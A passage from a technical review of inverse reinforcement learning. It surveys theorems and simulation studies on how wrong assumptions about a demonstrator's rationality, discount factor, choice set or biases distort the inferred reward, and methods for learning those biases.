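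The proof relies on demonstrators who are nearly indifferent between their options. With $\beta = 1$, someone who values tea at 0.01 more than coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it at 0.01 less chooses it 49.75% of the time. Changing the probability of choosing tea by half a percentage point therefore makes one demonstrator's behavior match the other's, although their preferences are opposite and the distance between their rewards is 1.

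Skalse and Abate concede that this example alone isn't very worrying, since observers could exclude tiny rewards. But they show that setting a minimum reward size doesn't help. Rewards can be large and still express as weak a preference as before, such as 1,000 for tea and 999.99 for coffee.

A minimum on the strength of the preference does help, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. If the observer knows that the rewards for the two drinks differ by at least 1, then a demonstrator who prefers tea chooses it at least 73% of the time, while one who prefers the other drink chooses tea at most 27% of the time, so no small change could make one look like the other. The same holds for larger problems if the canonical form can be neither too small nor too large. Within such limits, different canonical forms give different policies, and a standard continuity argument shows that rewards a fixed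 distance apart give policies that differ by at least some fixed amount. The upper limit is needed because very strong preferences all produce nearly the same behaviour, in which the demonstrator almost never makes a mistake. The theorem therefore matters mainly for demonstrators who are close to indifferent or close to perfect.

#### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

If the observer's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, no model that is unaffected by shaping is robust within any margin below 0.5, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of any error in the dynamics and any model that is unaffected by redistribution. Both results hold whichever discount factor or dynamics we use to judge the inferred reward.

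The figure of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.95, the observer's is 0.9, and we compare rewards at 0.9. Shaping a zero reward with 0.95 gives a reward $R^\dagger$. Demonstrators with rewards $R^\dagger$ and $-R^\dagger$ are indifferent between all policies, so they behave identically and the observer infers the same reward for both. At 0.9, however, the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. The inferred reward must therefore be at least 0.5 from one of them.

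The result is worse if we judge at the demonstrator's own discount factor of 0.95. The ambiguity is then in the observer's model, under which two opposite rewards explain the same behaviour, and no margin below 1 is safe.

A distance of 0.5 between two rewards that both express preferences corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between their canonical forms. Orthogonal rewards, whose canonical forms are at right angles, are 0.71 apart, so Skalse and Abate overstate somewhat when they call a distance of 0.5 very large and say it corresponds to nearly orthogonal rewards. In the table above, swapping the two less popular drinks produces a distance of 0.5 without changing the best choice. The distance of 1 in the proof, however, does mean opposite preferences.

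### How much the worst case matters

All these theorems assume that the observer sees the demonstrator's exact policy, which would take unlimited data. Skalse and Abate list this as a limitation, but having less data doesn't make the negative results any milder, because the error in estimating the policy adds to the misspecification. The assumption matters more for the positive results. For example, the theorem that a wrong coefficient does no harm doesn't show how many demonstrations an observer needs.

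A more serious objection is that robustness is defined only by the worst case. One troublesome pair of rewards breaks the guarantee, even if nearly every other pair is harmless. In the discount example, the troublesome reward gave 90 for entering a room and subtracted 100 for leaving it. Few people have preferences like that, and an algorithm that penalises large rewards would choose the zero reward instead.

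The worst case can arise even with an ordinary demonstrator, though. As the previous section noted, any behaviour has explanations that fit equally well but imply almost opposite preferences at another discount factor. The only protection is a reason to believe one explanation over another.

Skalse and Abate answer the objection by restricting the set of rewards. Suppose the true reward belongs to some class of likely rewards with probability $1 - \delta$, and the algorithm always chooses a reward from this class if one fits. If the model is robust within a margin $\varepsilon$ on that class, the inferred reward lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The class might contain only simple rewards, or only sparse ones, which are zero almost everywhere.

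In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate show that the positive results still hold when the set of possible rewards is restricted, but the negative ones may not. Their example is the class of rewards that are nonzero for only one transition. A wrong discount factor is harmless there, but only because the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. A more optimistic theorem would therefore need to restrict the rewards, but this result doesn't provide such a theorem for any realistic class.

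In a slightly richer class of reward functions, the error in the inferred reward can shrink with the error in the assumed discount factor. Suppose that an office worker can take a biscuit now, fetch a coffee that takes ten steps, or do neither, and that the observer knows nothing else carries a reward. The coffee gives a reward of 3 and the true discount factor is 0.90, so the coffee is worth $3 \times 0.90^{10} \approx 1.05$ at the moment of choice. If the worker is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can recover this discounted value from the choice probabilities. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 divides it by $0.91^{10}$ and infers a reward of 2.69, which is 10% too low. An observer who assumes 0.95 infers 1.75, which is 42% too low. The error shrinks because the class excludes rewards on the intermediate steps, so they cannot contain a hidden potential.

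The restriction works only if the class contains the true reward. Skalse and Abate point out that this is not straightforward to ensure. If the worker also dislikes walking past the manager's office, the observer will attribute that dislike to the coffee.

Small reward classes also often contain no reward that fits the data exactly. For example, rewards that depend only on the state can reproduce few policies, and usually can't reproduce behaviour produced under a different discount factor. An algorithm would then return the closest fit, for which the framework gives no guarantee because it covers only rewards that reproduce the observed policy exactly.

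## Measured effects of wrong demonstrator models

Worst-case theorems show how bad an inferred reward could be, but not how bad it usually is. Experiments can measure the usual error if the experimenter knows the demonstrator's true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that nobody knows real people's true rewards, so they simulated their demonstrators. Most of the other evidence also comes from simulations.

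### Planning biases

Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation. For example, their myopic demonstrators count rewards over only the next few steps, and their optimistic ones plan as if good outcomes were more likely than they are. In 20 random MDPs with ten states each, an observer watched up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to compare 64 candidate rewards. The score was the observer's log loss on the true reward, so lower is better, and an observer that learns nothing scores $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$.

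When the observer knew the bias exactly, seven of the eight kinds of bias could make demonstrations more informative than those of an optimal demonstrator. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. A driving task shows how a bias can help. A simulated driver merges into a lane with slower cars, and the observer has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed:

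| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learns almost nothing. Drivers who plan fewer steps ahead go off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, but they behave in only two ways, which limits what the observer can learn. The gain of 0.696 is about what an observer gets when behaviour splits four rewards into two pairs ($\ln 2 \approx 0.693$), and 0.562 matches a split of three and one.

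These gains disappear if the observer has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who assumed the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with a coefficient of 10. Unlike the Boltzmann-rational agent defined earlier, theirs foresees its own mistakes. The wrong model did much more damage than any difference between the biases, and the observer could do worse than one who ignored the demonstrations altogether.

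One example is a myopic agent on a five-by-five grid of ice, with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The agent plans at most four steps ahead and goes to the bottom reward because the top one is beyond its horizon. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, since such an agent would not take that path otherwise.

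An invented example shows how badly this mistake can mislead the observer. Suppose that the bottom reward is worth 1 and is three steps away, the top one is worth 4 and is six steps away, nobody slips, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The two paths are then worth 0.97 and 3.77. With a coefficient of 10, the observer's model assigns the bottom path a probability of about $e^{-28}$, less than one in a trillion. If each reward could be any whole number from 0 to 4, the observer's log loss would be about 30, compared with $\ln 25 \approx 3.2$ for a uniform guess over the 25 possible reward pairs. With a coefficient of 1, the bottom path would have a probability of 0.06. The large loss therefore comes from combining the wrong bias with great confidence in the demonstrator.

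The observer could avoid most of this damage with an imperfect model. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or confusing two forms of myopia (a short horizon and a low discount factor), still gave much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

### Small errors in the model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of the demonstrator gives a nearly correct inferred reward. They measured model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real and predicted action probabilities, and reward error as the squared distance between the true parameters $\theta^*$ and the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$.

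The first result is that, if actions are continuous, then for any dataset there is a demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. These intervals are so narrow that the divergence between the demonstrator and the model hardly changes, but they contain all the recorded actions, and the likelihood depends only on those.

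In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward parameter says which end the demonstrator prefers. The demonstrator prefers 0 but has a peculiar attraction to a minute interval around 1, where the probability density is a billion times higher than the model predicts. An observer who sees the single action 1 infers the opposite preference. Hong and colleagues require the recorded actions to be the demonstrator's most likely ones, but this refers to density. If the interval is $10^{-12}$ wide, the demonstrator picks an action from it less than once in a thousand choices. They accept that the construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice. (The printed theorem also overstates the guaranteed error. It promises more than half the largest possible squared distance, which is impossible if the inferred parameter lies in the middle of its range. A quarter is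 correct.)

Their second result is positive, and assumes that the log probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters. This means that it curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least $c$. With unlimited data, the argument is short. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average of minus the log probability that the observer's model gives to the demonstrator's actions, so that $\tilde\theta$ minimises $L$. Then

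$$\frac{c}{2}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; L(\theta^*) - L(\tilde\theta) \;\le\; D$$

where $D$ is the divergence between the real behaviour and the model's prediction at the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The first inequality holds because $L$ rises at least that fast on either side of its minimum. The second holds because $L(\theta)$ is the divergence at $\theta$ plus a constant, and a divergence is never negative. The squared error is therefore at most $2D/c$.

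How useful this bound is depends on $c$. In the earlier example with one state and two actions, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the first action. Suppose the divergence is 0.01, as it is when the predicted probability is 74% and the true one is 80%. If the observer knows the weight lies between −3 and 3, then $c$ is 0.045 and the inferred weight is off by at most 0.67. If the weight could be anywhere between −10 and 10, $c$ is 0.000045 and the bound is 21, which is more than the width of the whole range.

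Strong concavity can also fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid where moving up is optimal if one reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As the reward rises, the action becomes less attractive and then more so again, which a concave function cannot reproduce.

Their experiments tested how errors grow under more natural biases. On three small grids, the agent could settle for a nearby reward of 1 or cross dangerous ground to reach a goal, and the observer had to infer the goal's value. Some demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip, and others discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position and some demonstrators misjudged the power of their engines.

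A test with human data used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander and a policy trained to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model was a mixture of this policy and a nearly optimal one, and the inferred position became steadily more accurate as the human policy's share of the mixture grew. This is encouraging, but each increase moved the model directly towards the correct one, and a researcher who adds a plausible bias to a model can't be sure of doing the same.

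### Options the demonstrator never had

An observer can infer the wrong reward from a sensible choice if it is wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive, brightly packaged peanuts and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper pack will infer a preference for bright packaging.

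The simulations used four 20 by 20 grids, each with a goal and patches of lava. The demonstrator picked the best route from one set, while the observer assumed a Boltzmann-rational choice from a different set. Regret was the true reward lost by acting on the observer's inference instead of the one it would have made with the correct set. Negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Observer's mistake about the options | Best route really available? | Mean regret |
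|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The first two figures are mirror images because swapping the real set with the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret if the demonstrator would choose the same route from either set. In that case, the average regret must be zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

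The last row is so much worse because the demonstrator's choice can then be the worst option the observer knows about. Suppose the only real routes cross five and six squares of lava, and the demonstrator takes the one with five. An observer who forgets the six-square route, and imagines one route with two squares of lava and another with none, will conclude that the demonstrator likes lava. Remembering the six-square route would give the observer some evidence that the demonstrator avoids lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that observers err towards assuming too many options.

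The average regret of 2.06 comes from a few extreme cases. There were 24 cases of each kind, the median regret was zero in every row, and the largest loss was 24.7. The sets were also random, unlike real oversights. In a separate test with a more realistic oversight, the regret was 0.67. The demonstrator considered only routes that ended at the goal, so it took a long route through lava when it could have avoided lava by never finishing.

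### A misjudged rationality coefficient

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, compared observers who assumed a rationality coefficient of 1 with observers who first estimated it from 20 pieces of feedback given by demonstrators pursuing known rewards. The observers then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When simulated demonstrators were very erratic, assuming a coefficient of 1 led to much worse inferences than using the estimate, which did about as well as the true coefficient.

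Overestimating the coefficient did more harm than underestimating it. If a demonstrator makes a choice that is worse than the best one by 1, an observer who assumes a coefficient of $\beta$ gives that choice a probability of at most $e^{-\beta}$ under the true reward. This bound is 0.37 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.007 for $\beta = 5$, so an observer who assumes too high a coefficient can rule out the true reward after one mistake. An observer who assumes too low a coefficient only learns more slowly.

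Ghosal and colleagues also claim to prove that the true reward is always among the best fits to a perfect demonstrator, whatever coefficient the observer assumes. The proof omits the denominator of the choice probability, and the claim is false. If a person values tea 1 unit more than coffee and always picks tea, a reward difference of 2 fits those choices better than the true difference of 1 at any positive coefficient, although the observer still learns which drink the person prefers.

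Estimating the coefficient can partly make up for a bias that the model leaves out. It reduced regret for myopic demonstrators and for those who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for optimistic ones. Myopic behaviour looked about equally erratic under every reward, so an estimate from one task carried over to another. For optimists, the best coefficient varied with the reward. Inference could still fail with a stable coefficient, because nearly every candidate reward fitted the behaviour of extremely myopic demonstrators equally well.

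The coefficient also determines which kind of evidence is worth collecting. Demonstrations were more informative than choices between two trajectories when people were very consistent, but less informative when people were erratic. An observer who overestimates how well people demonstrate may therefore request the less informative kind of evidence and also misinterpret it.

Researchers tested this with seven volunteers on a slippery grid that made demonstrating difficult. Each volunteer pursued five assigned rewards, so the researchers knew the true rewards. Estimating the coefficient improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to show how much coefficients vary across a population.

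### Demonstrators who are still learning

All these demonstrators follow a fixed policy, but people often improve while someone is watching. Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators at different stages of learning in Lunar Lander by stopping their training early, and found that the error in the reward again grew smoothly with the error in the demonstrator model. Each demonstrator was frozen at one stage, so none improved during its demonstrations.

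*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators that change as they learn. The analysis is mathematical, with no experiments. It first considers a "no-regret" learner, one whose average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. An observer can learn the best action by assuming that it is the learner's latest one, but cannot be certain of anything more about the rewards. For example, a learner who always takes the first action has no regret whether only that action gives a reward or all actions give the same reward, so an observer cannot tell these two cases apart.

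The observer can infer more if the learner's estimates converge to the truth while its choices stay Boltzmann-rational. The observer can then treat the whole history as if it came from one fixed policy, because the early mistakes become a shrinking share of it. For example, if someone picks tea on half of the first 100 mornings and on 80% of mornings after that, the true difference in reward is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. After 1,000 mornings the overall share of tea is 77%, which implies a difference of 1.21, and after 10,000 it implies 1.37. This works only because the learner never stops making mistakes, even once it knows the rewards almost exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a realistic picture of human limitations.

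Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner believes at each moment instead of the truth. Their learner plays several slot machines and favours the ones that seem most likely to be the best. It picks machine $a$ with probability

$$q_a = v\Big(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\Big)$$

where $\mu_a$ is its estimate of the machine's average payout, $\sigma_a$ is its uncertainty, $v$ is a known increasing function, and $\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The uncertainties depend only on how often the learner has tried each machine, so an observer who knows its initial uncertainty and the noise in the payouts can calculate them. Inverting $v$ then gives the differences between the learner's estimates.

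The inversion becomes unreliable once the learner consistently favours one option. If $v$ is the normal distribution function, an error of half a percentage point in $q_a$ shifts the result by about 0.01 standard deviations when $q_a$ is 50%, but by up to 0.25 when $q_a$ is 1%. The observer also needs to know $q_a$, which a single choice does not reveal, so in one set of simulations the learner kept its beliefs fixed for 500 to 2,000 choices at a time, which no person would do.

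### Human and artificial demonstrations

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices matter in methods such as GAIL and AIRL (*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, 2021). For two simulated-hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, they had demonstrations from both a human operator and a trained agent.

AIRL's reward formula worked best with artificial demonstrations, while GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ worked best with human ones. With human demonstrations, it also helped to use smaller discriminators, regularize them more, and train on the states without the recorded actions.

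Orsini and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference between the formulas. With a perfect discriminator, AIRL's formula puts an unlimited penalty on visiting states that the demonstrator never visits, while GAIL's formula caps the penalty. The human operator could stop when the job was done, but the imitating agent had to continue for 200 steps, so it could not match the human's states exactly. People also pause to think, which a policy based only on the current state represents poorly.

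Skalse and Abate's remark that people differ from the standard demonstrator models is based on a study that concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones when testing imitation methods. The study supports the remark only indirectly. Its artificial demonstrator was a trained agent that need not follow any of those models, and some of the differences between the human and artificial demonstrations came from the recording procedure. The study also measured how well agents performed the task, not whether they had learned the right reward.

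### Where practice looks milder than theory

The experiments confirm that ordinary mistakes, such as a short planning horizon or a forgotten route, can reverse an inferred preference without any adversarial construction. They also show that with only five demonstrations, a wrong coefficient can let one slip outweigh the rest of the evidence. Skalse and Abate's theorems don't cover this problem because they assume the observer sees the exact policy, in which case a wrong coefficient does no harm.

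Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inferred reward, whereas Hong and colleagues found that small errors did little damage. The results differ because the observer in Hong and colleagues' grids already knew every reward except the value of the goal, which ruled out a hidden potential, as in the earlier example of the office worker.

The positive theorem of Hong and colleagues also excludes potential shaping. Shaping a reward doesn't change the likelihood, so if the parameters allow shaping, $c$ is zero and the theorem gives no bound. Skalse and Abate object that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and that Hong and colleagues leave the concavity condition largely unexamined. Skalse and Abate's earlier objection to Euclidean distance matters little when the only parameter is the position of a landing pad.

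The mild results therefore apply best when someone already understands a task well and needs to estimate one or two numbers. They are much weaker evidence about inferring everything a person cares about, because far more rewards then fit the same behaviour. Most of these tests also evaluated the inferred reward in the environment where the demonstrations took place, or by its distance from the true reward, so they don't show how well it would transfer to other environments.

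## Learning or correcting the demonstrator model

The errors described in the previous section came from assuming the wrong demonstrator model. An obvious remedy is to learn the model from the demonstrations along with the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is the rule that turns any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

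Every reward fits every policy, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Suppose that someone smokes every day. All of these pairs explain it:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Smoking is good | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing matters | Smokes whatever the rewards are |
| Smoking is bad | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
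| Smoking is pleasant now but bad later | Gives in to temptation |

In general, if a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ fit the behaviour, so do the reward $-R$ and a planner that does the opposite of what $p$ would do.

Watching the person in more environments doesn't help with this ambiguity, unlike the ambiguity that remains when the demonstrator model is known. Swapping the rooms in the corridor showed whether the demonstrator liked coffee only because the observer knew how the demonstrator planned. An unrestricted planner could do anything after the swap.

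### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The pairs with strange planners may seem contrived, but a preference for simple explanations does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Any such program can also produce the policy, with a few extra lines that run the planner on the reward, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy. The first three pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines, so they are among the shortest.

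They argue that a sensible pair would be longer, because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so the policy doesn't determine them. If the sensible pair is 450 bits longer than a contrived one, a prior that halves with each bit makes the contrived one $2^{450}$ times as probable.

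The argument assumes that the observer sees only behaviour, that the planner can be anything, that program length is the right measure of simplicity, and that the sensible pair is much longer than the policy.

The last premise is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture. Suppose that people did apply a short planning rule to a short reward. The shortest program for their behaviour might then consist of that rule and reward, and a contrived pair would need the same program plus extra code. If that code took 50 bits, simplicity would favour the sensible pair by $2^{50}$ to 1. The main evidence against such a rule is that people have looked for one for thousands of years without success.

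The result about opposite rewards holds without the conjecture, but it shows only that the two pairs have similar lengths. Even a 20-bit difference would make one pair about a million times as probable as the other. Which pair was more probable would depend on the programming language, so comparing lengths is a poor way to find out what someone wants.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Someone could choose a language in which the sensible planner-reward pair has a very short description, but only if they already knew which pair that was. Counting running time as well as length still ranks contrived pairs among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because some contrived pairs have a trivial planner and others have a trivial reward.

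The remaining premises concern what the observer may know or assume. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

An observer could also use evidence other than behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent and think his confidence means she will lose. The steps of her reasoning would distinguish the two explanations, but only if the observer knew what the symbols in her reasoning stood for.

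IRL can still be useful for prediction. Rawat and Rust describe a model with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. The impossibility result matters when the inferred reward has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

### Naming the biases

The most direct remedy is to replace the unrestricted planner with one limited to a short list of known biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Its model allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$.

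With $k = 1$ and delays measured in days, someone offered \$100 in 30 days or \$110 in 31 days prefers the \$110, because it is worth \$3.44 now and the \$100 is worth \$3.23. On day 30, the same person takes the \$100, because waiting a day halves the value of the \$110.

A "naive" agent doesn't foresee such reversals. On its way to a vegetarian café, it passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A "sophisticated" agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In one test, a simulated agent chose doughnuts on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. A model that assumed no time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts, while Evans and colleagues' model assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café.

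Of 50 people who judged the same three trips, 54% also thought that the agent preferred the café. The standard error is 7 percentage points, so this majority could be due to chance. A separate experiment gave clearer support: after seeing evidence that the agent liked the café, 120 people rated explanations of a single trip, and they rated those involving temptation highest.

People in these experiments were judges, not demonstrators. The results therefore show that some of the model's assumptions match those people make about each other, but not that its inferences are correct.

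Chan and colleagues found that a known bias can even make demonstrations more informative. However, the biases the observer considers have to include the one the demonstrator actually has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

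### Learning the planner

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments, and trained a neural network to turn a map and a reward into a policy. This assumption isn't enough, because a demonstrator who maximises $R$ everywhere still looks the same as one who minimises $-R$ everywhere. They tried two ways to distinguish between such demonstrators.

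One way to learn the demonstrator model is to train a network on tasks whose rewards the observer already knows, which drops the assumption that only behaviour is available. The algorithm then holds the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards until the network's output matches the demonstrations. The other way assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The algorithm first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

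They tested both on 14 by 14 grids with 8,000 simulated demonstrations, of which 7,000 had known rewards in the version that used them. There were six kinds of demonstrator, including myopic and overconfident ones, and a noisy version of each. These are average percentages of the highest possible reward, earned by planning with the inferred rewards:

| Planner used to infer rewards | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
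|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates optimal agents | 87 | 47 |
| Network that imitates Boltzmann-rational agents | 75 | 85 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network with a near-optimal start, then trained jointly | 87 | 86 |
| Network trained jointly from scratch | 3 | 3 |
| Exact soft value iteration | 96 | 48 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracies hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. This is true for demonstrators without noise, where exact planning did best. With noisy demonstrators, both learned planners did much better than exact planning, probably because the exact planner did not allow for enough noise. The comparison did not include an exact planner with the right noise level.

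The network trained from scratch illustrates the impossibility result. The rewards it inferred were almost useless, but it predicted the demonstrators' moves on new grids better than any other method. For an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the network with a near-optimal start. Good predictions, even in new environments, are therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

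No people took part, and Shah and colleagues doubt that people have the same biases in different kinds of task.

### Consistent mistakes

The MCE model treats every mistake as a fresh accident. If someone walks to work by a slow route for four days, and the observer knows that they want to arrive quickly, the model still predicts the fast route on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead assume that the person settles on a whole policy, with better policies more probable:

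$$P(\pi \mid R) \propto \mu(\pi)\, e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, and $\mu(\pi)$ describes which policies are common before rewards are considered. In the experiments, $\mu$ favoured policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. This replaces the unrestricted planner with one that can make any consistent mistake but rarely makes one that greatly reduces expected return.

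Suppose $\beta J$ is 3 higher for always taking the fast route than for always taking the slow one. With the $\mu$ used in the experiments, the model gives the slow route a probability of 12% on the first day and 92% after four days of slow-route demonstrations.

Habits also weaken the evidence about rewards. Suppose the observer doesn't know which route the walker prefers and compares this reward with its mirror image, which favours the slow route equally strongly. One walk along the slow route favours the mirror image by 7 to 1. If the walks were independent, four of them would favour it by about 2,500 to 1. Under the policy distribution, the four walks favour it by only 15 to 1, and no number of identical walks can raise the odds above 20 to 1.

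Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. On all three kitchen layouts, the standard model predicted people's actions no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on other people's games, although it learned about each player only during a game of less than three minutes.

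This is good evidence that people's mistakes are consistent, but the observer already knew the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference and leave testing this to future work. A model that allows for habits can mistake a real preference for a habit when inferring rewards.

### Different dynamics

Sometimes the demonstrator plans well but faces different dynamics from the learner, as when their cars handle differently. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) still assumes a competent demonstrator but drops the assumption that the observer knows the dynamics.

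In their example, the agent chooses once between an action that leads to a good state, with reward 1 per step forever, and an action that leads to a bad state, with reward −1 per step forever. The demonstrator always chooses the good action but slips into the bad state 10% of the time. The learner never slips, so an MCE learner can match the demonstrator's state visits only by choosing the bad action 10% of the time, as if the slips were preferences. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this lowers its expected return from 9 to 7.2.

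The robust version adds an imaginary opponent who takes control with probability $1 - \alpha$ and chooses the worst action. If $1 - \alpha$ is 10%, the opponent accounts for all visits to the bad state, and the learner's own policy always chooses the good action.

Viano and colleagues also prove that ordinary MCE loses at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, \max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d$$

where $d$ is the largest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, added up over next states. In the example, $d$ is 0.2 and the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss and as large as the whole range of possible returns. They call the bound tight, but the example confirms only that the loss can grow in proportion to $d$.

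On simulated grids, the robust method stayed close to the best possible performance as the demonstrator's floor became more slippery, while ordinary MCE got worse. When the demonstrator's and learner's floors were similar, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than ordinary MCE. The main results use whichever of four values of $\alpha$ performed best, and a user couldn't identify that value without knowing the true reward. A rough estimate of the demonstrator's dynamics would help the user choose $\alpha$.

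These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that any error in the dynamics can ruin the inferred reward, because Viano and colleagues measured how well the learned policy performed and considered only rewards that depend on the state alone.

### Limits on how badly each person performs

Another approach does without any formula for mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask only for a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. They keep every reward $r$ that satisfies

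$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

where $J_r$ is expected return under $r$, on a fixed scale. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set.

Suppose a journey has two junctions, and the better road at each is worth 1 more than the other. One driver chooses correctly only at the first junction, and another only at the second. In their pooled trips, each road is chosen half the time, so MCE inference assigns equal value to the two roads at each junction.

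With a limit of 1 for each driver, the true reward and its exact opposite both stay in the set, because each driver makes one mistake under either. An all-zero reward also satisfies the limits. Kim and colleagues prove that the limits alone can exclude every reward under which the true optimal policy performs badly if the demonstrators meet a certain condition, but these two drivers don't meet it.

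To choose a reward from the set, they add a policy known to be worse than the demonstrators and pick the reward that most separates this policy from the demonstrators' average. This recovers the true reward if the worse policy takes the wrong road at both junctions.

The method was tested on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew one shortcut. Performance was measured by how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were evaluated under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043, compared with a drop from 0.564 to 0.550 for a maximum entropy method. The measure is incomplete because a reward that values everything equally would have a shortfall of zero, which is a perfect score.

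A second experiment avoids this problem. Five artificial demonstrators could each use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score responses from their examples. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct response above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward.

The limits must be loose enough to include the true reward but strict enough to exclude many others. When suitable limits aren't known, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

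### Asking about neglected features

People may also attend to some parts of a task and neglect others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, let the rationality coefficient vary between states. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own coefficient:

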